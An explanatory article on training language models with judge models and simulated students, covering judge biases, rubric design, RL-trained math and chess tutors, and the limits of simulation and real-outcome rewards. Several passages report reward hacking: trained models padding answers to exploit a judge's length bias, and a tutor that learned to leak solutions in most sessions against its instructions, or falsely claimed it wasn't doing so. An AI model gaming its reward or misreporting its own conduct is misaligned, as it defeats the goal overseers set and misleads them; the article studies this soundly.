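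The judge in this experiment both learned from and graded mathematics problems. Physics was new to the trained model, but physics answers are also right or wrong. For the chat requests described above, Aggarwal and colleagues used an untrained judge, and they leave training one for such work to future research. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a judge that has learned to spot errors in proofs would also spot a discouraging comment on an essay. To train a judge on essay comments directly, somebody would have to supply the correct verdicts, and a judge that learned them from a stronger model would also learn that model's preferences.

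### Random and systematic errors

A judge that is wrong a fifth of the time may do almost no harm to a training run if its mistakes are random, but may ruin the run if they follow a pattern. If a pass-or-fail judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 20% of cases, good comments score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but training still pushes the model toward good comments. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work on programming by three of them, in which random errors in up to 20% of test results lowered performance by only about one point.

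Patterned errors don't average out the way random errors do. Suppose a judge's scores for essay comments are typically off by 0.2 in either direction, and the judge also scores long comments 0.05 too high. On one long comment, the random error is typically about four times as large as the bias. Averaged over 10,000 long comments, the random error shrinks to about 0.002 (0.2 ÷ √10,000), but the bias is still 0.05. Over a long training run, a model graded by this judge would therefore learn to write long comments.

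Judges do tend to favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five different judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers hit a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. With a generous limit, this model scored 0.322 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. With the short limit, on a subset of the test, it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. For another judge, penalizing length fixed most of the problem without lowering the score. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a Claude Sonnet judge, which led to more answers hitting the maximum length.

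Some biases come from properties of the model's output that the judge isn't shown or doesn't assess. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages against a judge. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language text it had been given. The judge also wasn't shown the model's hidden reasoning, whose length drifted. The developers recommend penalising such properties only when they leave a permitted range. For essay comments, that could mean a penalty above 200 words and no bonus for being shorter.

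They also tried mixing checkable rewards back in, but that didn't work. One reason a mixture can fail is that filtering changes its proportions. Suppose half of the groups have checkable rewards and a judge scores the rest, and the trainer discards groups whose answers all get the same reward. If that removes 44% of the checkable groups and hardly any of the judged ones, the checkable share falls from 50% to about 36% (0.28 ÷ 0.78).

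A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't show whether its errors will harm training. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as possible judges and used 12 of them to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. They measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed with those of three expensive models, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but training with Gemma gave one of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before.

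GRPO may be part of the explanation, because it uses only the differences between attempts' scores. A judge that is too harsh on all eight attempts by the same amount therefore produces the same update as a fair one. A judge that is right about most criteria but consistently favours the wrong attempt can damage training. F1 doesn't capture this difference because it treats every criterion alike.

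Plesner and colleagues show that a judge needn't be expensive, but their title is a little too reassuring. Gemma 4 26B captured 95% of the available improvement on average, at about $0.45 per thousand graded answers, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Grading a run with 96,000 attempts would therefore cost about $43 instead of $12,800. But they picked Gemma after seeing the results, and very weak judges did harm. They also ran no dedicated test for biases that training could exploit. Their reference judges were themselves language models, although two human experts found no errors in a sample of 50 verdicts. According to Plesner and colleagues, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges, shows that models can learn to exploit a judge's biases.

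Aggarwal and colleagues saw a larger failure with a small judge that compares answers with a reference. It agreed with people on 83% of the 168 disputed mathematics answers, and about 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A model trained with it on complicated answers averaged 9.5% across several tests, down from 13.3% before training. The same training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed with people 95% of the time, raised the average to 31.8%. On problems with simpler answers, the two judges led to nearly the same results. Random errors at this rate should have done less damage, so the model may have exploited a pattern in the small judge's errors, though Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test for one.

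Using several judges can help if they have different biases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, with the same rubrics. Averaging two judges' scores didn't beat using the better judge alone. Ignoring the attempts on which they strongly disagreed helped more. The trainer replaces the reward for such an attempt with the group's average, which makes its advantage zero, so it doesn't affect the update. Doing this for about 5% of attempts raised the score for one pair of judges from 0.307 to 0.347.

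The best version also gave more weight to confident judges. Each judge is a language model that assigns a probability to each possible rating, and its weight is 1/(1 + the variance of that distribution). If one judge puts all its probability on 4 out of 5, its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its average rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 3.7. This weighting, together with dropping disputed attempts, reached 0.364. On GPQA-Diamond, the combination was not significantly better than the best single judge.

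These results may be partly luck. Liu and colleagues varied how many of the most disputed attempts to drop. On a smaller test, dropping none gave 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273, and dropping 5% gave 0.330. It is hard to see why dropping so few attempts would lower the score that much, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of the gaps, including some of those between judges. GPT-4o mini, the best of the five judges, also graded the test, but the rankings stayed similar when another company's model regraded the answers.

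Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring disagreements between the judges could discard cases in which one correctly notices a danger that the other misses. It also doesn't remove biases that the judges share, such as a preference for long comments, because those biases don't make them disagree.

### Who writes the rubric

In Gunjal and colleagues' smaller experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by people, and clearly better than those the model wrote without reference answers. So experts may not need to write every rubric, but their knowledge is still needed. A school could ask a few good English teachers to comment on a thousand essays and have a model turn each comment into criteria. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) does without a written rubric. Instead, a judge learns the standard from examples of good answers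 while the model trains against that judge. In one experiment, this method overtook training with the true automatic check, though only after longer training. The risk for a school is that the judge learns to reward something incidental, such as the teachers' habit of starting with the pupil's name.

Experts reviewing finished work also notice things they wouldn't have thought to put in a rubric beforehand. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, suggests studying finished attempts at length, using several models to look for where each attempt went wrong. Brown would then condense the findings into rubric questions that are easy to reuse. For example, a teacher might read fifty comments, see that pupils ignored every one with more than three suggestions, and add a limit on suggestions to the rubric. Brown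 would automate much of this work but have human experts decide whether the behaviour is good and whether the goal is the intended one.

Careful drafting of a rubric can't settle a disagreement between experts. Suppose one teacher gives a weight of 5 to discussing the argument and 2 to correcting the spelling, and a colleague does the reverse. A comment that deals only with the argument scores 5/7, or 0.71, on the first rubric and 2/7, or 0.29, on the second. If the developer averages the weights, that comment and one that only corrects spelling both score 0.50, so training favors neither, which doesn't match either teacher's view of a good comment. A better solution is to write the school's policy into the task's instructions and reward the model for following it, so that the same model can serve both teachers.

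Often nobody makes the choice deliberately. The developers of the Indian-language model compared their judge with labels from another model but had not checked it against the preferences of people who speak the languages. A developer who asks a commercial model to grade essay comments from 1 to 10 likewise adopts whatever that model's makers taught it about good feedback. Such a standard can also change without notice. *QUBRIC*'s developers had to use a newer judge for their additional experiments because Claude Sonnet 4, which they had used for testing, was no longer available. They regraded the models they were comparing to put the scores on the same scale.

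## Training a tutor on simulated students

A judge model can grade a comment on an essay as soon as the tutor model has written it. A tutoring session also needs a student, because the tutor's next message depends on how the student answered the last one. Real students respond too slowly for training, and a trainer can't make them forget a session and start again, so some developers use a simulated student, a language model that plays the student's part. They can then start eight sessions with the same student and the same problem.

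The method is still uncommon. Of the 88 studies of AI tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, only 14 used simulated students.

### How one session earns a reward

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor model entirely on simulated sessions. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training changed only the tutor. The sessions used 10,000 math problems, each with a single numerical answer. The researchers chose problems that the student could solve on its own between 1% and 60% of the time, so that it had something to learn but could succeed.

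Each session has four steps:

1. Either the student opens with an attempt at the problem, which may be wrong, or the tutor opens the conversation. The choice is random.
2. The two take turns until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach 16 messages.
3. The student writes a full solution eight times, with the conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
4. The judge decides whether the tutor gave the solution away, and whether its manner was suitable, with short, patient messages that leave most of the talking to the student. It answers each question twice, and a single rejection among the four verdicts means that the session fails.

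The main part of the reward combines the last two steps:

reward = solve rate + (accepted − 1) × λ

"Accepted" is 1 if the session passed and 0 if it failed. The developer chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for failing. The tutor also gets a small bonus for ending the conversation and a small penalty for messages over the length limit.

Suppose one tutor tells the student the answer. The student then gets 75% of its solutions right, but the judge rejects the session. Another tutor only gives hints, and the student gets 25% right, but the judge accepts the session.

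| Session | Solve rate | Judge | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor tells the answer | 0.75 | Rejects | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Tutor guides | 0.25 | Accepts | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two sessions earn the same reward at λ = 0.5. Training favours telling at lower values and guiding at higher ones. The researchers used GRPO with eight sessions per problem. If the tutor tells in six of them and guides in two, then at λ = 0 each telling session has an advantage of +0.58 and each guiding session has one of −1.73. At λ = 1.5 the signs reverse, so training makes guiding more likely. Training applies the advantage only to the tutor's text, since the student isn't supposed to change.

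A solve rate can't exceed 1, so with λ = 1.5 every accepted session earns a higher reward than every rejected one. But the penalty has no effect when the judge rejects all eight sessions in a group, because subtracting 1.5 from every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged. Training then favours the session with the highest solve rate, which may well be the one in which the tutor gave the most away. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, in which every rejected session gets −λ regardless of the solve rate, so a group of eight rejected sessions produces no update. At λ = 1, the hard version's tutor leaked the solution in 5.3% of test sessions, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary version.

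The method is cheap. A run took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost about $400. It covered roughly a fifth of the problems, or about 16,000 sessions at 2.5 cents each. At 15 minutes per session, real pupils would have needed 4,000 hours.

### Solving more problems or giving fewer answers away

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems with the same simulated student. A judge from a different model family, Gemma3-27B, decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution. The first column of figures shows how many percentage points the student's solve rate rose from before the session to after it.

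| Tutor | Rise in solve rate | Sessions that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judge's verdicts alone | 7.6 | 3.4% |
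| GPT-4o, with tutoring instructions | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty for giving away the answer, the tutor learned to do so in nine sessions out of ten, although its instructions forbade this. Tutors trained with a low penalty also found subtler shortcuts, such as asking the student to complete a sum like "2+3=?" that was the last step of the solution. The student could solve about 25% of the problems alone and the tutor about 66%. A tutor could therefore raise the solve rate by roughly 41 points just by handing over its own answers, and the one trained without a penalty achieved most of that gain.

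With the tutor trained at λ = 1.5, the student's solve rate rose nearly twice as much as with the untrained model, and the tutor leaked less than a fifth as often. Training could therefore improve both measures at once, at least with this student, even though there was a trade-off between them among the trained tutors. That trade-off wasn't smooth, since raising λ from 0.75 to 1 increased leaking. This suggests that differences of several points between settings may be chance.

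Both parts of the reward seem necessary. The tutor trained only on the judge's verdicts hardly ever leaked answers, but it helped the student less than the untrained model did. The judge also isn't instructed to check whether the mathematics is right. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as a good example a session about someone who pressed a calculator's square-root key instead of its squaring key and got 9. The student has to work out what the squaring key would have shown. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor says the answer is 81, claims it isn't giving the answer away, and then congratulates the student for saying 81. The solve rate is the only part of the reward that depends on the right answer, so only it could penalise this session.

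Training taught the tutor to hold back and ask questions, but not to diagnose errors. On MathTutorBench, a separate test of tutoring skills, a learned scorer rated the replies of the tutor trained with λ = 1.25 above a human teacher's in 57% of cases, up from 37% before training. But its score for locating a pupil's mistake fell from 0.39 to 0.35. A version trained to imitate sessions that the judge had accepted scored 0.45, but it became worse at mathematics itself. Its MATH500 score fell from 75.4% to 66.0%, while an RL-trained tutor's fell only to 73.6%. A pupil who thinks that 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12 needs a tutor that can spot the mistake without simply correcting it, so a developer might want to combine the two methods, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest.

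### Why a higher solve rate isn't learning

The simulated student writes its final solutions with the conversation still in its context, so the solve rate measures whether the conversation contains enough to reach the answer. It can hardly measure whether the student could solve the next problem, because the student model's weights never change. If the trainer removed the conversation, the model would retain nothing from the lesson.

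The solve rate is closer to the practice score in the Turkish trial than to the unaided exam, so a tutor could raise it without teaching anything. The judge's veto is meant to prevent this. It is based on the plausible theory that pupils learn more when they do the thinking, but the experiment doesn't test this. LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, leaked the fewest answers and got the highest score for teaching quality, but barely raised the solve rate. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it withholds too much. It may instead be the best teacher in the table, and results from a simulated student can't settle the question. No real students took part, and the researchers say that measuring learning would require a delayed test.

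A trainer could measure learning somewhat better by testing the student on a different problem after the session. If the conversation was about 3/4 + 1/8, the student could then try 2/3 + 1/6 with the conversation still in view. The tutor would gain nothing if it had only given the answer, 7/8, but might if it had got the student to explain common denominators. However, because the student could still read the conversation, this wouldn't test whether it remembered the explanation.

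### How simulated students differ from children

The student in this experiment is also more cooperative than many real twelve-year-olds. Its instructions say that it will face a test at the end and should work with the teacher, who has more experience.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on how closely simulated students resemble real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how often they solve problems and in the kinds of errors they make. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025), teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language, and inconsistent from one message to the next.

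Part of the cause is that a language model can already add fractions but has to imitate a student who can't. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox. According to Yang and colleagues, the model sometimes solves problems that are beyond the student it is playing, and sometimes misses problems that the student would get right.

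These differences affect what a tutor learns. A simulated student that gets stuck may say, in a full sentence, that it doesn't see why the denominators have to match. A real pupil is more likely to say "I don't get it" or nothing at all, so a tutor trained on the simulation never practises finding out what is wrong. The simulated student also reads every word, which gives the tutor no reason to be brief. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had to encourage brevity through the judge's instructions and the length penalty, because the student's reactions wouldn't have taught it.

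Differences between simulated and real students matter when they change which session appears to help more. If a simulated student's success rate is 20 percentage points higher than real pupils' after every kind of session, it does no more harm than a judge that is equally lenient to every attempt. But suppose real pupils learn more from three short hints than from one long explanation, while the simulated student does better after the explanation. Training would then push the tutor toward long explanations, which help real pupils less. Adak and colleagues warn that an exploitable simulator can lead training to reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing. They also point out that a simulator may sound realistic but react unrealistically to what the tutor does. Reading transcripts would not reveal these unrealistic reactions, though it would reveal stilted language.

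### Building the student's knowledge by hand

One response is to specify what the simulated student knows instead of relying on a language model to act it out. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each problem into the pieces of knowledge it requires and records which pieces depend on which. For 3/4 + 1/8, a student might need to know what a denominator means, how to rewrite 3/4 as 6/8, and how to add fractions with the same denominator. The trainer decides which of these the student has mastered at the start. The student also gets a profile of five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, ability to express itself, and attention.

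Before each student reply, one model chooses the type of action the student will take, such as trying the next step, showing a misconception, asking for help or going off topic. A second model writes a matching reply. The simulator then updates the list of mastered pieces based on what the tutor and student said. All sessions in a group start with the same knowledge and profile, so the tutor's advantage doesn't depend on getting an easy student. The trainer can also make inattentive students as common as they are in the school.

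A judge scores each whole session on eight qualities, including accuracy, not leaking the answer, adapting to the student, emotional support and encouraging students to think about their own thinking. An unfinished session gets zero on all eight. PEARL then rounds each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. This keeps GRPO from magnifying some trivial differences, since 0.70 and 0.71 both become 0.7. Rounding can also enlarge small differences, since 0.59 and 0.61 become 0.5 and 0.7. The training computes a separate advantage for each quality and averages the eight, so that a quality with widely spread scores doesn't outweigh the others.

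PEARL also slightly reduces the reward for sessions that run longer than the shortest finished one in the group. The deduction is smaller than the gap between rounded scores, so a session that rounds to a higher score on a quality always gets a higher reward for it than a shorter session that rounds lower. But if all eight sessions round to the same score, only length separates them, and training pushes the tutor toward shorter sessions at full strength, even though the deduction is small.

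On simulated students, Chang and colleagues' tutor averaged 84.2 out of 100 across the eight qualities, compared with 69.1 for the model they started from, Qwen3-30B-A3B. About two thirds of the gain came from just two of them:

| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging students to think about their own thinking | 37.0 | 82.6 |
| Not leaking the answer | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Managing how much the student has to take in | 72.3 | 86.9 |
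| Adapting to the student | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| Guiding by questions | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| Accuracy | 85.7 | 88.6 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro, another company's model, gave these scores, so the tutor didn't just learn to suit the judge used in its training. But the tutor had trained with the kind of simulated student used in the test, and the rival tutors had not. RL also doesn't account for the whole score. Before RL, the model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's tutoring sessions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 78.6 on the same test. Gemini-3-Flash, with only instructions to teach by questioning, scored 90.4. Chang and colleagues report that blind comparisons by teachers confirmed their tutor's lead over other open tutoring systems. This is better evidence than any of the automatic scores, though teachers' approval doesn't measure learning either.

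A hand-built simulated student gives the trainer control, but the rules for how it learns are still guesses. If the simulator marks "common denominators" as mastered whenever the tutor asks a good leading question, the tutor will learn to ask leading questions. Only records of real learners can show how often such questions lead to mastery.

### Fitting the student to real records

Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, used such records to train a simulator of each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 pupils learning mathematics. Few people leave enough data to train a language model, so the training had two stages. The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of 100 to 200 learners in a subject. They then trained a separate copy on each person's own records, about 1,000 for a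 chess player, 153 for a mathematics pupil and 73 for a writer.

Pooling players' records in the first stage improved the chess simulator's predictions. When the researchers instead used only one player's own records, repeated to fill the same amount of training, accuracy on that player's moves fell from 51% to 46%, averaged over three players. In mathematics, the individual stage consisted of only three updates, so those simulators probably differ little from one another.

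Yang and colleagues measured the simulator's fidelity and responsiveness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Fidelity is how closely the simulator's response to a new problem matches the learner's own. In chess, this is the share of positions in which it picks the player's move. In mathematics, it is the share of multiple-choice questions on which it picks the pupil's answer, right or wrong. In English, it is how closely the rate and types of errors match the learner's. Responsiveness is how often the simulator switches from a learner's wrong answer to the correct one after receiving a tutor's guidance. They compared the simulator with GPT-5.4, which received a description of the learner and instructions to play the part.

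| Subject | Fidelity, trained simulator | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, trained simulator | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.515 | 0.232 | 0.907 | 0.719 |
| English writing | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.642 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.918 | 0.710 |

In one chess position, three players made three different moves, and their simulators predicted all three correctly. But the simulators' input included a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves from a player's rating. GPT-5.4 didn't get this list, so comparing the simulators with Maia2 alone gives a fairer estimate of what the new training added. Maia2 scored 0.454, which puts the gain at about 6 points.

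In mathematics, the pupils had answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would have a fidelity of 0.706, higher than the trained one's 0.638. The trained simulator can still be useful because, unlike a student who is never wrong, it makes mistakes for a tutor to correct. But it predicts poorly which mistakes a particular pupil will make, and those are the mistakes a tutor most needs to practise on.

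Responsiveness is harder to interpret, because a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more realistic student. A perfect score would mean a student who always reaches the right answer after one piece of guidance, which real students don't do. For chess and mathematics, language models wrote the guidance after the fact, so no real player or pupil responded to it. The English corrections came from real teachers, but the score compares the simulator's answer with the teacher's correction rather than with what the learner wrote next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that reaching the correct answer is the signal a tutor needs. They leave the comparison with real reactions to future studies.

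The training data have the same limitation. Every example with guidance ends with the student giving the correct answer, so the simulator was never trained on cases where guidance fails. In a test on chess, a simulator trained without any examples with guidance had a responsiveness of 0.167, compared with 0.826 when those examples made up 2.5% of the training mix. The simulator may have learned a general habit of finding the best answer after someone comments, rather than how people take advice.

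### The chess tutor

Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor, and had people judge the result. In each attempt, the tutor receives a position and a bad move that a real player made there, and writes guidance. The simulated player reads the guidance and chooses a new move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, rates both moves, and the tutor's reward depends on the improvement. They used the pooled simulator, not the individual ones, so the tutor trained on a typical player.

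Chess suits the method unusually well because Stockfish can grade the simulated student's move almost perfectly, but it is uncertain whether a real player would have made that move. The simulator's results suggest a bias. It found the best move 99.6% of the time when the guidance explained the correction, but 76.5% when the guidance only asked questions. A tutor rewarded only for better moves could therefore learn to tell players what to do, much like the mathematics tutor trained with λ = 0.

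The reward had two further terms that counteract this and other faults:

reward = move improvement × style factor × board factor

The improvement goes through a function, tanh(x/500), that keeps it between −1 and 1, where x is the change in Stockfish's rating in hundredths of a pawn. A gain of 500, or five pawns, gives 0.76. The style factor is e^(−2(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the guidance teaches by asking questions. The board factor falls when the guidance seems to misdescribe the position, for instance by naming a piece that isn't there. If the board description is fine, guidance that gains five pawns earns 0.76 × 0.82 = 0.62 when p is 0.9, but only 0.76 × 0.17 = 0.13 when p is 0.1. So style can change the reward nearly fivefold. (The multiplication misfires when the new move is worse than the old one. The improvement is then negative, and an inaccurate description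 brings the reward closer to zero, which makes the attempt look better.)

Eight competitive chess players rated the guidance without knowing which tutor had written it. Accuracy is the percentage of responses without a seriously misleading error. The other two columns are ratings from 1 to 5. For personalisation, the raters had to imagine a student who prefers to learn through questions.

| Tutor | Accuracy | Quality of guidance | Personalisation |
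|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| RL with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| RL with the trained simulator and the two extra terms | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The third tutor is clearly the best, but we can't tell how much the better simulator contributed. The tutor's largest gains are in accuracy, which the board factor rewards, and in personalisation for a student who likes questions, which the style factor rewards almost directly. Yang and colleagues count these factors as an advantage of having one's own simulator, because both are computed from the trained simulator's internal states, and GPT-5.4's owner doesn't expose that model's states. This is a reasonable practical point, but they could also have used the two factors to adjust the score of GPT-5.4's move, or trained a tutor on their simulator without the factors. Either experiment would have separated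 the effect of the simulator from the effect of the factors.

Guidance quality is the measure least directly connected to the extra terms. On this measure, the lead is 0.23 points out of 5 over the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 and 0.32 over the tutor without RL. Among the three strongest raters, those leads fall to 0.20 and 0.14.

The study is also small, with 74 annotations of 30 positions. Raters found no serious errors in 56 of the 74 annotations without RL, 53 with GPT-5.4 as the student, and 67 with the trained simulator. The difference between 56 and 53 could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that training on a role-playing GPT-5.4 makes a tutor less accurate. The trained simulator's lead of 11 or more is harder to dismiss, but several raters often judged the same response, so the 74 annotations carry less information than 74 separate responses would. The raters also judged only the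 text of the guidance, and nobody checked whether players who read it got better at chess.

### People in other jobs

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that dependence on how other people react will hold back AI in most professions, not only teaching. He borrows the robotics concept of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when behaviour learned in a simulation is used in the real setting. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting what it called years of experience in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without further changes. The same approach failed in an experiment on hammering a nail. A hammer shifts in the robot's hand, whereas a floor stays still underfoot, and a small error in simulating the forces can lead the robot to a technique that works only in the simulation.

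Lee groups Go, programming and mathematics with walking. A program follows the same rules in training as in use, so what a model learns about code carries over. Almost every white-collar job, by contrast, involves other people and the wider world, which he considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI agents will take over finance, law or social work in 2027 as they did software engineering in 2026. He accepts that models have improved quickly at office tasks that turn one document into another, but those tasks don't involve people who react to what the model does.

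The tutoring experiments support part of this. The tutor trained with λ = 0 found a technique that worked very well on its simulated student but that most teachers would reject. Such a failure can be harder to notice in a tutor than in a robot. A robot that has learned to hold a hammer wrongly will visibly miss the nail, but a tutor that has learned to suit a simulated student may look fine for a whole term.

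Yang and colleagues' simulators show that some human behaviour is predictable enough to learn from records, and that a tutor trained against such a simulator can produce guidance that strong players prefer. "Almost impossible" is therefore too strong a description of simulating reactions as narrow as a chess move or an answer on a worksheet. But these are also the easiest human reactions to simulate, because there are few possible responses and the records are enormous. The chess data came from a single month of games on a website with millions of players, and the mathematics data from 1.75 million answers, but no comparable archive exists of how parents react to hearing that their child is falling behind.

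In any job, even a large archive contains only people's reactions to what workers actually said. When RL leads a model to try something else, the simulator's output is extrapolation, and training will favour actions whose results it overestimates. For example, a simulator of call-centre customers fitted to calls in which staff rarely offered a discount in the first minute would have little basis for predicting how customers respond to an agent that always offers one that early.

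Lee's argument is weakest where a simulated person mainly supplies information. As in the invented lawsuits, a task writer can plant a fact, such as rent from a second flat that an accountant's client mentions only if asked. The client doesn't need a convincing personality for this to be good practice. A doctor's questions to a patient can work in a similar way. Yang and colleagues mention Roleplay-doh, a system in which experts write principles for how a simulated patient should behave. This puts professional knowledge into the simulation without requiring thousands of recorded consultations.

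The argument is strongest where the desired result is a person's reaction, as in calming an angry parent, persuading a client to settle or keeping a class interested through the school year. In these cases the simulated person is in effect the grader, so any error in the simulation becomes an error in the reward. Most jobs combine this kind of work with work whose result is something other than a reaction. A lawyer interviewing a witness needs to get the facts but also has to judge how the witness will come across in court, and a simulated witness is much better practice for the interview than for that judgement.

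Lee names two alternatives for robots that can't be trained in simulation. A company can pay people to demonstrate the task, or it can put an imperfect robot to work and let it improve by trial and error. Both are much slower and more expensive than simulation, and a tutor trained the second way would make its mistakes while teaching real pupils.

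## Rewarding real outcomes instead of simulated ones

A tutor model that learned on the job, from real students, would not need a simulated student and so would avoid the simulation's errors. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems in general should learn this way.

They mainly object to grading by "prejudgement". An expert who scores a tutor's explanation is predicting whether it will help. If the tutor happens to find a way of teaching fractions that works but looks odd to the experts, training will remove it, so the graders' judgment limits how good the model can get. A "grounded" reward comes from what happens afterwards, such as the exam results of someone learning Spanish from an AI assistant. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it, instead of guessing from the recipe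 as an expert grader would.

Silver and Sutton also want models to pursue goals over months or years, and to accept steps that at first bring no benefit or do harm. A tutor might let a class struggle with fractions for a week because classes that struggle this way do better later in the year. A judge that scores one session at a time would probably penalise the tutor for this.

Silver and Sutton's evidence comes from subjects where success is easier to check. The mathematics system AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Its success doesn't show that exam results could also serve as a training signal. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes time, as drug trials do. They count this as a possible safety benefit, because it may slow down AI self-improvement.

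Foody extends his forecast about pupils' test scores to closed sales and perhaps even finished bridges. But he maintains that intermediate rewards will always be critical, a claim that deserves some suspicion because his company, Mercor, sells the means of providing them. The rest of his forecast runs against Mercor's interest, since a model that could learn from exam results alone would need less of what the company sells.

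### How many pupils one comparison takes

Suppose a developer has two versions of a fractions tutor, and the new one really does raise test scores by 0.1 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, a worthwhile gain for a change in software. The standard formula for the number of pupils needed to detect it is:

pupils in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ (improvement in standard deviations)²

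The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The result is 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 pupils in each group, so a single comparison of two versions takes about 3,140. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many.

This assumes that the developer can assign each pupil to a version separately. If whole classes of 25 have to use the same version, and 15% of the variation in scores is between classes, each group needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many pupils, or about 7,200.

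One pupil's exam result is weak evidence of how good a tutor is. If two versions of the tutor truly differ by 0.1 standard deviations in their effect on exam scores, a random pupil taught by the better version outscores a random pupil taught by the other only about 53% of the time. A unit test, by contrast, scores every attempt at a bug fix separately, often within seconds.

RL could in principle use such a weak signal, because no single update has to be statistically significant. A reward that favours the better version 53% of the time still pushes the model in the right direction on average. But meaningful progress would require an enormous number of pupils, and the developer would still need the large comparison at the end to find out whether the training had worked.

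### Delay, credit and consent

A course that lasts five months produces at most two or three sets of exam results a year. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the language model behind the tutor, and the results would then apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

A late reward also makes it hard to tell which actions contributed to the outcome, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If an AI tutor gives a pupil 60 lessons and sends 30 messages in each, one exam score has to serve as the reward for 1,800 messages. GRPO would raise or lower the probability of all of them together, including a message that confused the pupil about denominators.

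One remedy is a value function, a model that predicts the final result from the situation so far. If a pupil's predicted exam score rises from 61 to 64 after the lesson on common denominators, the tutor can receive a reward of 3 points the same day. Silver and Sutton say that language-model training has largely bypassed value functions, and they want to revive them for long tasks. But the tutor then trains on a prediction, which may be wrong for lessons unlike those in the records. Adak and colleagues describe another method, which estimates how much a reply contributed by playing out what might follow it. A real pupil can't go through several versions of the same term, so this method needs a simulated student again.

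Experimenting on pupils also raises an ethical problem. RL learns from differences between attempts, so some attempts have to be worse than others. When the student is real rather than simulated, a bad session wastes part of a child's education instead of a few cents of computing. An ordinary trial has a fixed plan and end date, which an ethics board can review and parents can consent to. A tutor that keeps learning from its pupils has no end date, and its developer can't tell parents in advance what it will try.

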